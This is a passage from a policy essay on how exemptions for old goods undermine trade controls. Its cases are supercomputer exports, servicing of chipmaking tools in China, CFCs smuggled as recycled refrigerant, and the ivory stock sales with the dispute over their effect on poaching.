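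The restrictions on the Cray, along with the high cost of foreign supercomputers, encouraged Indian engineers to build their own from commercially available processors. The best known, the Param 8600, appeared in 1992 and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second. More than 30 Param computers went into service, including some in Canada, Germany and Russia. The safeguards may well have kept the Cray from being misused, but they also helped create a supply of computers that the United States did not control.

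Licences could also restrict resale. The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a buyer was civilian, and in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the 50 countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that 101 of the first 938 notifications drew objections and that only 16 of these sales received licences. All 16 licences barred the buyer from passing the computer on without Commerce's approval.

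Nine of the blocked or delayed sales were to buyers who had already received powerful American computers without a licence. Officials could stop these buyers from getting more but had no easy way to recover the computers already delivered.

Congress also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to these countries after the law passed. Inspectors recorded the serial number, looked for upgrades and asked who could use the computer remotely. They noted whether security was suspiciously strict for a civilian site.

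In the first year, exporters reported 390 such computers. Commerce visited 103 of the 199 outside China but only one of the 191 in China. The Chinese government refused visits to the 105 computers shipped before its June 1998 agreement with Commerce. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese certificate that inspectors needed, which American exporters didn't yet have to obtain.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were satisfactory, but an unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military user. The satisfactory results offer little reassurance, because inspectors had seen almost none of the computers in the country that bought the most. GAO had also pointed out in 1998 that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it; a buyer could run weather forecasts during a visit and weapons simulations afterward.

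Commerce warned that visits would soon become impossible as computers became cheaper and more powerful, though GAO noted that Commerce had no analysis showing when. The 1999 increase in the thresholds did not solve this problem, because it left the inspection law unchanged. A civilian buyer in China could now get a computer of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence, while Commerce still had to visit computers of just over 2,000 MTOPS that had arrived since November 1997.

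The higher thresholds therefore exempted many new sales from licensing, but the old computers still had to be inspected. Commerce thought it was futile to seek visits to the older exports in China. GAO agreed that many of them would no longer need a licence if sold again, but replied that the law still required the visits. Some of these obligations have lasted. According to eCFR's *High performance computers*, exporters still had to report certain shipments in July 2026.

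### Joining old computers together

A performance threshold for single computers may not stop a buyer who links several weaker ones. An advisory committee assumed in 1995 that linked workstations would deliver 75% of their combined power. On that assumption, ten computers rated at 1,000 MTOPS each would provide 7,500 MTOPS, above the 1996 limit for civilian buyers. If linking works this well, officials who release old computers because each one is slow may underestimate what the whole stock can do.

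Goodman and colleagues agreed that nobody could control such clusters, since buyers could assemble them from ordinary workstations and free software. But they thought the 75% figure far too optimistic for most problems. Data moved between linked workstations 10 to 100 times less efficiently than between the processors of a single powerful machine. Clusters did well at problems like image analysis, where each workstation could work on its own part, but badly at those like weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results.

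For this reason, the study didn't use clusters to determine the lowest workable threshold. This was reasonable in 1995, but it depended on networks staying slow. The study itself cited a simulation in which 256 workstations, given a much faster network and better software, modelled air pollution faster than a 16-processor Cray. Goodman and Wolcott's 1998 follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still found hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

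GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled computers. CRS's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of high-end personal computers as a high-performance computer. The United States could hardly have solved the problem by controlling smaller computers again, because millions of them were already abroad by then.

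### Servicing chipmaking tools in China

Supercomputer makers relied on their maintenance staff to learn how customers were using the machines. The mid-range computers that the Stanford study described as uncontrollable could run for years with little or no support, so their makers had fewer chances to check on them. Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a government can restrict tools already abroad by limiting who may service them. By contrast, governments have often let owners of old cooling equipment keep buying refrigerant for it.

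Since October 2022, US rules have required Americans to get a licence before servicing equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Servicing by foreign companies is a harder question, especially in the case of the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography machines print the patterns on chips. US and Dutch controls have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 and restrict some older models, but the company still services machines for Chinese customers.

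ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in November 2026 that ending this service would not necessarily stop the machines. He said another company would take over at once, and ASML would no longer be able to see how the machines were running. He added that some other toolmakers had already stopped servicing equipment in China and that the factories using it were still operating (王, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, 2026).

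Fouquet has a commercial reason to say this, since ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. His examples also don't show how well the factories run without the original manufacturer, and even a modest loss of output might satisfy supporters of a ban. But he is probably right about the loss of information, because a company can't observe machines that its engineers no longer visit. ASML also says tighter controls would speed up Chinese development of rival machines (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). India's response to the restrictions on its Cray makes this plausible, although lithography machines are much harder to build than computers assembled from commercial processors.

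The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools. It was one of three export-control measures that lawmakers moved into the annual defence bill in July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The October draft would have barred ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

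Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that ASML and similar companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China. This could work better than a ban if officials grant permission on condition that engineers report what they see. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, which might also give Chinese factories time to stock up on parts.

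The Dutch government objects to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may do, and called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

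## Telling exempt goods from new ones: CFCs sold as recycled

Old refrigerators and car air conditioners leak, so their owners need more refrigerant to keep them running. The Montreal Protocol allowed for this by limiting each country's "consumption" of CFCs, meaning production plus imports minus exports, but not their use. Developed countries had to stop nearly all production by the start of 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), which set the American rules for the years after the 1996 deadline, confirmed that people could keep using CFCs produced or imported before then. They could also use gas that mechanics had recovered from other machines.

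Governments made this servicing exemption partly because equipment built for CFCs couldn't run on the new refrigerants, so a ban on refills would have forced owners to convert or scrap working machines. Recycling also kept gas out of the air. CFCs damage the ozone layer only after they escape, and a mechanic who can sell the gas from a scrapped refrigerator has a reason to capture it.

Countries also allowed international trade in used CFCs, partly because they expected it to replace new production. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1998) concluded that the trade was probably encouraging new production instead. Factories abroad were making CFCs that traders sold to Americans as used.

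### How new gas became "used"

Under the American rules, a CFC counts as used if someone has recovered it from equipment, whether or not anyone has cleaned it since. But a molecule of CFC-12, the most common refrigerant, is the same whether it left the factory last week or spent ten years in a refrigerator. *HFC Smuggling* (Welch 2017) adds that CFCs have no smell and travel in containers much like those of other industrial gases, so customs officers had trouble even confirming that a cylinder held CFCs.

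American import quotas at first covered new and used CFCs equally, so the distinction mattered little at the border. On 1 January 1994 the United States lifted the quota on used CFCs, in line with the international rules, and importers could then bring in any amount they described as used. Some relabelled new gas, and others contaminated it slightly so that it would look used in a laboratory test.

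The tax rules gave traders another reason to pass new CFCs off as recycled. From 1990 the United States taxed new and imported CFCs heavily, to speed the switch to other refrigerants. It exempted gas recovered and recycled within the country, on the assumption that someone had already paid the tax. Used gas from abroad was exempt from the quota but still taxed. Welch describes a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court confirmed that chemicals recovered from machinery in China didn't qualify for the exemption. A trader who got new gas through customs as "used" could also avoid the tax by claiming it had been recycled in the United States.

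By 1995 the tax had risen from $1.37 to $5.35 a pound. A 30-pound tank sold for about $250, of which $160.50, or 64%, was tax. That left an honest seller $89.50 to cover making, shipping and selling the gas, while a smuggler who paid no tax could charge $50 less and still have $200.

The tax was due to rise by another 45 cents a pound each year, which made fraud more profitable as the legal supply shrank. Smugglers could also buy CFCs cheaply, because factories in developing countries could still make them legally.

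### Miami, Russia and Germany

Operation Cool Breeze, a US Customs Service task force, had led to four criminal prosecutions in Miami by late 1995. In the largest, a court convicted Irma Henneberg of Fort Lauderdale on 34 charges of falsifying cargo documents. The false papers hid nearly 4,000 tons of smuggled CFCs, worth $52 million at retail. The unpaid tax was about $32 million.

Henneberg could smuggle CFCs without pretending they were used, because goods passing through an American port on their way to another country owed no tax and legally hadn't entered the United States. Henneberg's documents showed the CFCs leaving again, but they stayed. The servicing exemption still made such gas easier to sell. A customs official said everyone arrested so far had worked in the legitimate CFC trade. Their customers could lawfully buy CFCs, so a smuggled cylinder didn't look suspicious once it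 was in a warehouse.

Much of the early contraband came from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, has investigated the trade undercover since the 1990s. Its history of the trade, *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), describes brokers who bought new Russian CFCs and declared them recycled. In 1995 the European Commission licensed one British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. This should have seemed implausible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and nobody there had an incentive to recover old ones. The gas went to Britain, officially in transit to Latin America or the Caribbean, and ended up in the United States.

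British trade statistics suggest that importers largely ignored the licences. *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs* (Schoon, 1995) reported that the Commission had approved 500 tonnes of Russian CFCs for Britain that year, yet 3,800 tonnes had arrived in the first six months. It is unclear how the 500 tonnes relate to the 2,000-tonne licence, but the recorded imports exceeded the two combined.

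The German company Taifun imported CFCs and halons, ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from China under the name of a legal substitute. It then falsely told its European customers that the material was recycled from German military stockpiles. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 as "recycled" gas in the European Union.

A Belgian buyer became suspicious when cylinders arrived with Chinese markings. Taifun had claimed the gas was recycled, but tests found no impurities, so it couldn't have been. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. Over three years Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons. In 2001 its director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. If Taifun sold all its CFCs at $35 a kilogram, it received about $21 million more for them than it paid its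 supplier, roughly a hundred times the fine.

Purity tests can't catch smugglers who add the right impurities to new CFCs. In 1997 a Chinese trader told the Environmental Investigation Agency's undercover team that some customers asked for the gas to be made less pure so that it would pass as recycled. Recycling certificates are only as reliable as the companies that issue them, and Taifun's main supplier offered the team fake ones.

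### How much gas was involved

Most figures for the 1990s are rough estimates, some from people with an interest in the answer. *Unfinished Business*, Clark and Newman's 2001 report for the Environmental Investigation Agency, gives a worldwide figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says* reports the group's 1997 estimate for Europe.

| Who made or reported the estimate | Place and period | Amount |
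|---|---|---|
| US authorities | United States, 1994–95, CFC-12 only | 7,500–15,000 tonnes over two years |
| Industry and government jointly | United States, about 1995 | 40 million pounds (about 18,000 tonnes) a year |
| Welch, citing earlier work | United States, 1990s | More than 9,000 tons a year |
| Industry analysts | European Union, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year |
| Environmental Investigation Agency, in the Los Angeles Times | Europe, 1997 | 6,000–10,000 tons a year |
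| Clark and Newman | Worldwide, mid-1990s | About 20,000 tonnes a year |

These estimates can't all be right. If 18,000 tonnes a year entered the United States and at least 10,000 entered the European Union, the world total must have been well above 20,000. The US authorities' range equals 3,750–7,500 tonnes a year, less than half the joint estimate, although it leaves out other CFCs.

The lowest American figure is probably too low. Henneberg's gas alone would account for nearly half of it, if the gas was all CFC-12 and arrived in those two years, and a customs agent said there were bigger smugglers. The highest figures may be too high, because companies that made substitutes were losing sales to smugglers and wanted governments to act. A British environment official told Schoon that smuggling was probably happening, but on a smaller scale than those companies suggested.

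By any of these estimates, the trade was large enough to weaken the phase-out. The joint estimate equals about a quarter of the CFCs that American companies could then legally make or import. Clark and Newman's worldwide figure equals over 12% of global production of ozone-depleting substances at the time.

### The damage to substitutes

American CFC prices fell as legal supplies ran down, when they should have risen and encouraged owners to replace or convert old equipment. In about 1994 DuPont, the country's leading CFC producer, noticed that competitors were selling the gas for less than DuPont thought anyone could make it. DuPont then chose not to produce its full allowance for 1995. One of its environmental specialists complained that customers saw no shortage and so had no reason to stop using CFCs, while companies that had invested in alternatives lost business.

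In Britain, the refrigeration industry expected CFC prices to rise quickly after the European Union banned production from January 1995. Schoon reported that September that most prices had stayed flat or risen only slowly, but that the price of R502, a CFC refrigerant Russia didn't make, had risen rapidly. Smuggling from Russia fits this pattern better than large stockpiles of the other refrigerants do, though stockpiles might explain part of the difference.

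Cheap smuggled CFCs could even lead people to abandon a substitute they already had. Clark and Newman report that some car owners in the Philippines converted their air conditioners from HFC-134a, which doesn't harm the ozone layer, back to CFC-12. Smuggling can therefore increase the amount of equipment that uses CFCs, as well as supplying the machines the exemption was meant to cover.

Buyers also risked damaging their equipment. The American industry standard limited contaminants in recycled CFCs to 0.5%, but a trade association found smuggled gas with 5% to 7%. Contaminated refrigerant can leak through hoses and ruin an air conditioner.

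### Checking the gas's history

EPA responded in May 1995 by requiring importers to petition before importing each shipment of used gas above 150 pounds. They had to identify the gas's source, its exporter and any plant that had cleaned it, and describe its previous use where possible. Some companies wanted EPA to treat imported reclaimed gas (used gas that a plant has purified) as new, which would have ended such imports after 1995. EPA declined because it thought it could check whether a foreign plant had really purified the gas.

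Telling recycled CFCs from new ones proved harder than EPA expected. EPA received 182 petitions in 1997, and an importer could go ahead if officials didn't respond within 15 working days. Some petitions that EPA would have rejected were therefore approved automatically. Officials also had to rely on documents unless they visited every site where someone claimed to have recovered gas.

In August 1998 EPA drafted stricter rules that would have given officials 40 working days to review a petition and ended automatic approval. Importers would also have had to name the make and model of the equipment and provide dated proof of when the gas went into it. EPA withdrew these changes before they took effect because it had received twelve comments on them. It didn't issue a final version until December 2002, which took effect on 30 January 2003 (EPA 2002). By then the original petition system had lasted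 more than seven years.

In 2003, a Singapore trader told Environmental Investigation Agency investigators that smugglers were taking new CFCs into South Africa, putting them into refrigeration equipment at mines, then quickly removing the gas and selling it to the United States as recycled. Because the gas had come out of a machine, it arguably met the American definition of used gas. After learning of this, the US authorities stopped licensing imports of "recycled" CFCs from South Africa.

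In 1998 EPA considered banning all imports of used CFCs, which would have been much easier to enforce. Officials would have needed to identify only the chemical and the country it came from. American mechanics could still have recycled gas from American machines, and honest traders might not have lost much, since EPA thought in 1995 that little reclaimed gas was entering the country.

The main argument against a ban is that some countries may have had surplus gas and no good way to reuse it, and owners with no buyers might have released it. This seems a weaker concern than the fraud. The United States nevertheless kept the petition system. EPA (2019) made it more flexible for used halon from certain stockpiles and restricted the sale of chemicals known to have entered the country illegally.

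### Prosecution, licensing and a ban on use

American prosecutors had more success than the officials checking petitions. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants were convicted of smuggling ozone-depleting chemicals. Courts imposed $40 million in fines, $30 million in restitution and a total of 76 years in prison, and the authorities seized 900 tonnes of CFCs. On average, each defendant was sentenced to less than eight months in prison and nearly $600,000 in fines and restitution. The seizures were small compared with the estimated trade, so the threat of punishment probably deterred smugglers more than the loss of the gas did. Clark and Newman credit enforcement with much of the decline in smuggling to the United States, though they still called the country a lucrative market in 2001.

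In September 1997 the treaty's members adopted the Montreal Amendment, which requires each country to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals. Officials could then compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and seize unlicensed shipments. By August 2001, however, only 63 countries had ratified the amendment.

Some countries enforced their licences badly. Nepal introduced a licensing system in February 2001 and set that year's import limit at 26 tonnes. In the week between the cabinet's approval of the rules and their publication, traders arranged bank credit to import 368 tonnes. Much of Nepal's CFC gas had been going to India, where import taxes on it were about ten times as high.

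Licensing worked better once officials in different countries could consult each other quickly. In 2006 the United Nations Environment Programme launched an informal system for checking whether the exporting and importing governments had both approved a shipment. Consultations reported for a 2019 enforcement award prevented more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade among 11 countries.

The European Union went further and banned the sale and use of CFCs and halons, apart from some essential uses. This largely ended the servicing exemption that smugglers had exploited. Dealers could no longer justify selling CFC-12 by claiming it was recycled, since selling recycled CFC-12 was generally illegal too. Inspectors then only had to identify the gas, which they can do with a portable testing device.

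The ban put more of the cost on owners of old equipment, who could no longer refill it with CFCs, and it didn't eliminate the CFC market. In 2001 Clark and Newman heard of Danish refrigeration companies finding smuggled CFC-12 in cylinders labelled as HCFC-22, which was still legal. Chinese traders had begun offering gas labelled this way before the ban took effect, so the ban can't have been the only cause of the shift to false chemical names. But a false chemical name is much easier to disprove than a false claim that the gas was recycled.

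### Smuggling after CFCs

Smuggling continued with HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. American law again exempted old equipment. From 2015, new HCFCs could be used as refrigerants only in appliances made before 2020. In 2010 a court found Kroy Corporation guilty of importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth almost $4 million. Its methods included false declarations, fake transit shipments and hiding illegal cylinders behind legal ones. Mar-Cone Appliance Parts had to pay more than $1 million for buying and selling 101 tonnes of black-market gas.

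Illegal production of CFCs also resumed on a large scale. In May 2018 scientists reported more CFC-11 in the atmosphere than they would expect if countries were obeying the ban. Environmental Investigation Agency investigators then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 of 21 companies admitted using CFC-11. The treaty's reporting and licensing systems had failed to detect the illegal production for years. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Atmospheric measurements can reveal illegal production even when every document is false, though they can't show which cylinders contain the illegal CFCs.

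HFCs, the next generation of refrigerants, don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The European Union began reducing supplies in 2015, after companies stockpiled heavily in 2014. Reports of illegal imports appeared in 2016. Prices peaked in 2018 at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level, and smuggling surged. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that illegal trade equaled 20% to 30% of legal trade in 2021.

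Fake recycling seems to have been less important for HFCs. Companies with a quota may still import new HFCs, so a smuggler has to hide only the lack of a quota and doesn't need to pass the gas off as recycled. In one Spanish case, documents showed HFCs passing through Valencia on their way to Jordan, but the gas was sold in Spain, the same method Henneberg used in Miami. In 2022 Spanish and European investigators broke up the network responsible, arresting 27 people and seizing 111 tonnes of refrigerants worth €11 million.

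Inspectors can sometimes identify smuggled gas by its container. Disposable HFC cylinders are illegal in the European Union, and in a survey of 18 people in the industry, published in 2019, 72% had seen or been offered refrigerant in them. Indian officials had used the same clue two decades earlier, when smugglers brought in CFCs from Nepal in disposable cylinders that India banned. The smugglers responded by moving the gas into the larger, reusable cylinders common in India, so a mark on a cylinder can help inspectors only while the gas stays in it.

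European penalties have often been too low to deter smugglers. In 2020 a representative of the HFC producer Koura estimated that a smuggler could make €200,000 on one shipment, while the fine could be as low as €5,000. The European Union adopted stronger measures against illegal trade in 2024, but the Environmental Investigation Agency says governments still have to implement them. The agency also wants suppliers to trace HFCs to the final customer, which would let inspectors check a cylinder's history without testing the gas.

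## Whether legal sales of old stock feed illegal trade: ivory

When the European Union banned sales of CFCs, smugglers could no longer hide their goods in the legal trade. Many conservationists want ivory sales banned for the same reason. Some economists have argued instead that governments could undercut poachers by selling old tusks.

CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, lists species in appendices according to how strictly it protects them. It bans imports of Appendix I species for mainly commercial purposes but allows trade in Appendix II species with the right permits. In October 1989 the members voted 76 to 11 to move the African elephant from Appendix II to Appendix I, according to the Rhino Resource Center (2019).

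The treaty exempts old goods through pre-Convention certificates. An exporting country can issue one if it is satisfied that the owner acquired the item before the treaty's rules applied to it. CITES's *Implementation of Article VII, paragraph 2, concerning 'pre-Convention' specimens* sets the cut-off at the date the treaty first listed the species. The African elephant was already on Appendix II by 1985, so a tusk bought legally in 1988 doesn't qualify. The certificate must give the date of acquisition or confirm that it was before a specific date. The importing country may still refuse the certificate, so CITES wants holders to check with that country first.

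### The amnesty of 1986

In 1985 CITES members agreed on a system of export quotas for African countries that sold raw ivory. Traders elsewhere already held large stocks, much of them from poached elephants. The members gave these traders one chance to make their ivory legal. Any stock that a government registered by 1 December 1986 could enter international trade, whatever its origin. The members feared that otherwise countries would go on declaring newly poached tusks as "old stock" for years.

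Twelve countries and territories registered 118,884 tusks, according to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987). Singapore registered 55,819, Hong Kong 28,477 and Burundi 17,848. All of Burundi's tusks and most of Singapore's had left their countries of origin illegally, though importing them had been legal in Burundi and Singapore. CITES members had known they would be legalising some poached ivory, but most delegates hadn't realised how much.

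Registration made the tusks far easier to sell. Burundi's whole registered stock, 89.5 tonnes, went to Belgium in late 1986. Two traders in Djibouti had kept 301 tusks in a port warehouse since 1981 but missed the registration because they were abroad. In 1989 they found a buyer in Hong Kong, and the CITES secretariat told Djibouti that only a vote of the members could allow the sale.

The amnesty had some benefits. Singapore joined the treaty the day before the deadline, and non-member countries had to promise to follow the treaty's ivory rules before they could register any stock. Officials also recorded the marks on individual tusks in a database, which exposed a Hong Kong exporter who had falsified tusk numbers on shipments to Macau.

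But illegal trade continued. The secretariat estimated that at least 300 tonnes of ivory left Africa illegally in 1986, more than was traded legally. Dealers were also setting up carving workshops in places such as Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, because the treaty's controls were weaker on carved ivory than on tusks.

Burundi kept letting illegal ivory through until a new government banned the trade in November 1987. By 1989 that government was guarding about 84 tonnes, nearly as much as the country had registered three years earlier. CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi and Djibouti* (1989) explains that the government had confiscated 28 tonnes but couldn't seize the other 56 because the traders had valid import licences from the previous government. CITES officials suggested buying this ivory for no more than the traders had paid, so that the traders wouldn't profit.

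Burundi's government got permission to sell the confiscated ivory and invited bids in June 1989. Nobody bid, because the United States and the European Community had already decided to ban ivory imports. Fifteen years later Burundi was still looking for a solution, according to CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (2004).

The members therefore had three years' experience of quotas and registered stocks when they voted for the ban in 1989. The amnesty probably strengthened the case for the ban, because it had rewarded the traders who held the most poached ivory and hadn't stopped them or others from collecting more.

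### Two theories of legal sales

Ivory lasts for decades, so people can buy tusks and store them. *Elephants* (Kremer and Morcom, 2000) models how this can lead to extinction. Speculators who expect elephants to become rare buy tusks now, which raises the price and attracts more poachers, who then make elephants rare. A government can break the cycle by committing to a crackdown if the population falls below a certain level. If people wouldn't believe that promise, the cheapest alternative may be to build up a stockpile and threaten to sell it when elephants become scarce. *How not to treat elephants like fish*, a column on the research, explains that the government could also make the threat depend on the price.

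This argument supports keeping a stockpile rather than selling it regularly, because each sale leaves less to threaten speculators with. Speculators may also doubt the threat, since no country can legally sell its ivory abroad without the other members' consent, and a government that needs money may prefer to sell when prices are high, regardless of how the elephants are faring. De Alessi (2004), in *An Ivory-Tower Take on the Ivory Trade*, objects that the model is too far from real conservation and ignores private ownership of elephants.

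The simpler case for legal sales is that each buyer of legal ivory is one fewer customer for poachers. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, point out that even if this is right, 100 kilograms of legal ivory will usually displace less than 100 kilograms of poached ivory. Losing customers lowers the black-market price, and the lower price attracts others. With *Q* the amount of legal ivory sold, and *s* and *d* the percentage changes in illegal supply and demand when the price changes by 1%, their formula comes to

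poached ivory displaced = *Q* × *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

*The price elasticity of African elephant poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) estimated *s* at 0.4, which means poachers respond weakly to price. If *d* were 1, selling 100 kilograms of legal ivory would displace only about 29 kilograms of poached ivory.

Opponents of legal sales expect two other effects, which Hsiang and Sekar add to the model. A sale may create new buyers, because people feel less ashamed of owning ivory or wrongly assume that all of it is now legal. It may also make illegal ivory easier to sell, because sellers can pass it off as legal, just as some sellers passed off new CFCs as recycled. China required a card with a photograph for each legal carving larger than a trinket. Some dealers sold a carving without its card, then used the card for a similar piece made from smuggled ivory, and the cards themselves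 acquired a market value.

Legal sales of old ivory may take customers from poachers, or they may make smuggling cheaper. Either effect can last much longer than the sale, since a legal carving may circulate for decades. Prices alone can't show which theory is right, because either effect could lower them. If prices fall because smuggling has become cheaper, poaching may be increasing.

### The sales of 1999 and 2008

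In 1999 CITES let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell ivory from government stockpiles to Japan. Members presented the sale partly as a reward for protecting elephants well. Nobody had measured poaching consistently beforehand, so the sale's effect on it is unknown. The Born Free Foundation (2004), a campaigning group, counted at least 95.3 tonnes of ivory seized between 1998 and 2004, but without earlier figures this total can't show whether the sale increased illegal trade.

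The second sale took years to arrange. Members approved the sellers' stocks in stages from 2002. China's application to buy failed on a six-to-six committee vote in 2007 and succeeded only in July 2008. That autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45 tonnes from the same three countries and South Africa. Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016) describes the aim as flooding the Asian market with legal ivory to drive illegal dealers out of business.

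The ivory had to come from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed for animal control. CITES also required buyers to have approved domestic controls, and it barred the four sellers from proposing further sales for nine years. The Chinese and Japanese governments released the ivory slowly through official retailers, which made it easier to control but meant that little reached the market at once.

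### Measuring poaching before and after

CITES had prepared to measure the effect this time. After the 1999 sale it created a monitoring programme called MIKE, under which field staff at 79 sites in Africa and Asia record the elephant carcasses they find and judge how each animal died. The standard measure is the proportion of illegally killed elephants, or PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed carcasses ÷ all carcasses found

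Patrols that search harder should find more carcasses of both kinds, so extra effort shouldn't change the ratio.

Hsiang and Sekar analysed 562 annual PIKE figures from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013. They allowed for permanent differences between sites, fitted one trend up to 2007 and another from 2008, and measured the gap between them. Average PIKE was 0.34 before the sale and 0.50 afterwards, with a jump of 0.13 in 2008. Illegal killing increased by more than this suggests, because PIKE divides illegal kills by all carcasses, including the illegal kills themselves. At a site with about 13 other deaths a year, a rise in PIKE from 0.34 to 0.47 implies that illegal kills rose from 7 to 11.6, or by 66%.

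The jump can be attributed to the sale only if nothing else relevant changed suddenly in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar found no such jump in natural elephant deaths or in Chinese purchases of gold and jewellery. They also estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by 71%, but this figure is based on seizures, which depend partly on how hard customs officers look.

The timing is imprecise because the 2008 figures include about six months before the July announcement that China had become an approved buyer. Monthly figures exist, but CITES turned down Hsiang and Sekar's requests for them, citing its agreements with the countries that collect the data.

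### The dispute over small sites

The expert group that advises CITES on these data rejected Hsiang and Sekar's study. *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) argued that poaching had risen fairly steadily from 2006 to a peak in 2011. It also objected that the study gave every site equal weight, no matter how few carcasses the site reported.

Do, Levchenko and Ma examine the weighting in more detail in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* Of the 77 sites, 24 averaged fewer than three carcasses a year, while the seven largest accounted for more than half of illegal kills. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one of them can double PIKE. The researchers found the 2008 jump only at small sites, whether they set the cutoff at 2 carcasses, 20 or anywhere in between.

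| Analysis | Estimated jump in PIKE in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Hsiang and Sekar, main estimate | 0.129 (standard error 0.054) |
| Separate trends for each site | 0.143 (0.057) |
| 2005–10 only | 0.113 (0.076), not significant |
| 2006–09 only | 0.148 (0.117), not significant |
| Asian sites only | 0.130 (0.120), not significant |
| Including the incomplete data for 2002 | 0.098 (0.049), weakly significant |
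| Sites weighted by their average number of carcasses | 0.128 |
| Do and colleagues, weighted by number of carcasses | None beyond a steady upward trend |
| Do and colleagues, larger sites only | None |

Do and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on field staff's judgement by randomly reclassifying carcasses at the smallest sites from illegal to legal deaths. Changing 7 of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. MIKE received a large European grant at about that time, and better-trained rangers may have identified more deaths as illegal. PIKE counts a carcass with no known cause of death as not illegally killed, and the share of such carcasses was gradually falling.

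Hsiang and Sekar replied to the expert group in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016). They argued that weighting by the total number of carcasses biases the result, because heavy poaching produces more carcasses and so gives the worst years more weight. When they gave each site a constant weight, based on its average number of carcasses, the estimate was almost unchanged at 0.128. This answers the complaint about weighting well, but the estimate is harder to reconcile with the finding that the larger sites had no jump, since those sites dominate a weighted average. Some of the disagreement may come from unusual years, since Hsiang and Sekar dropped three extreme observations, including two from Kenyan sites where drought killed a great many elephants in 2009.

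The expert group had also suggested other causes for the rise in poaching, but most of them fit the dates badly. Shipping became cheaper in 2009 rather than 2008, according to the study the group cited. Member countries agreed in 2007 to the nine-year halt on new sales. Rhino, leopard and tiger poaching didn't jump in 2008, though Hsiang and Sekar admit that the data on those animals are poorer. They claim that the sale triggered the sudden increase in elephant poaching, not that it was the only cause of the rise.

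Prices are a more serious problem for their account. Do and colleagues plotted raw ivory prices in Africa and China and found no marked change in 2008. If poachers respond to price as weakly as the 2021 estimate implies, the price would have to more than triple to increase poaching by 66%. Cheaper smuggling could explain flat prices in China, but then dealers competing for tusks should have paid more for them in Africa. The price records are patchy, but a change that large should have shown up in them.

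Some evidence also suggests that the sale did not make ivory more acceptable. McAlpine (2023), in *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades*, reports that Yale-led researchers used machine learning to track Chinese opinion and found that it moved away from ivory after the sale. However, ivory buyers may not share the general public's opinion, and the finding has no bearing on whether legal ivory made it easier to pass off smuggled ivory as legal.

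Reanalysing these figures cannot fully settle whether the sale increased poaching. The sale affected every site at once, so researchers have no unaffected site for comparison, and the data cover only one such sale. Monthly figures could at least show whether poaching rose before July 2008. The present evidence is too fragile to support the claim that the sale increased poaching by two-thirds. It gives even less support to the hope that the sale would reduce poaching, because both sides agree that poaching was higher in the years after the sale than before it.

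### Dating a tusk with nuclear fallout

Legal ivory could also feed illegal trade if old tusks leaked out of government stores. Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations* by dating the deaths of elephants whose ivory was found in 14 large seizures.

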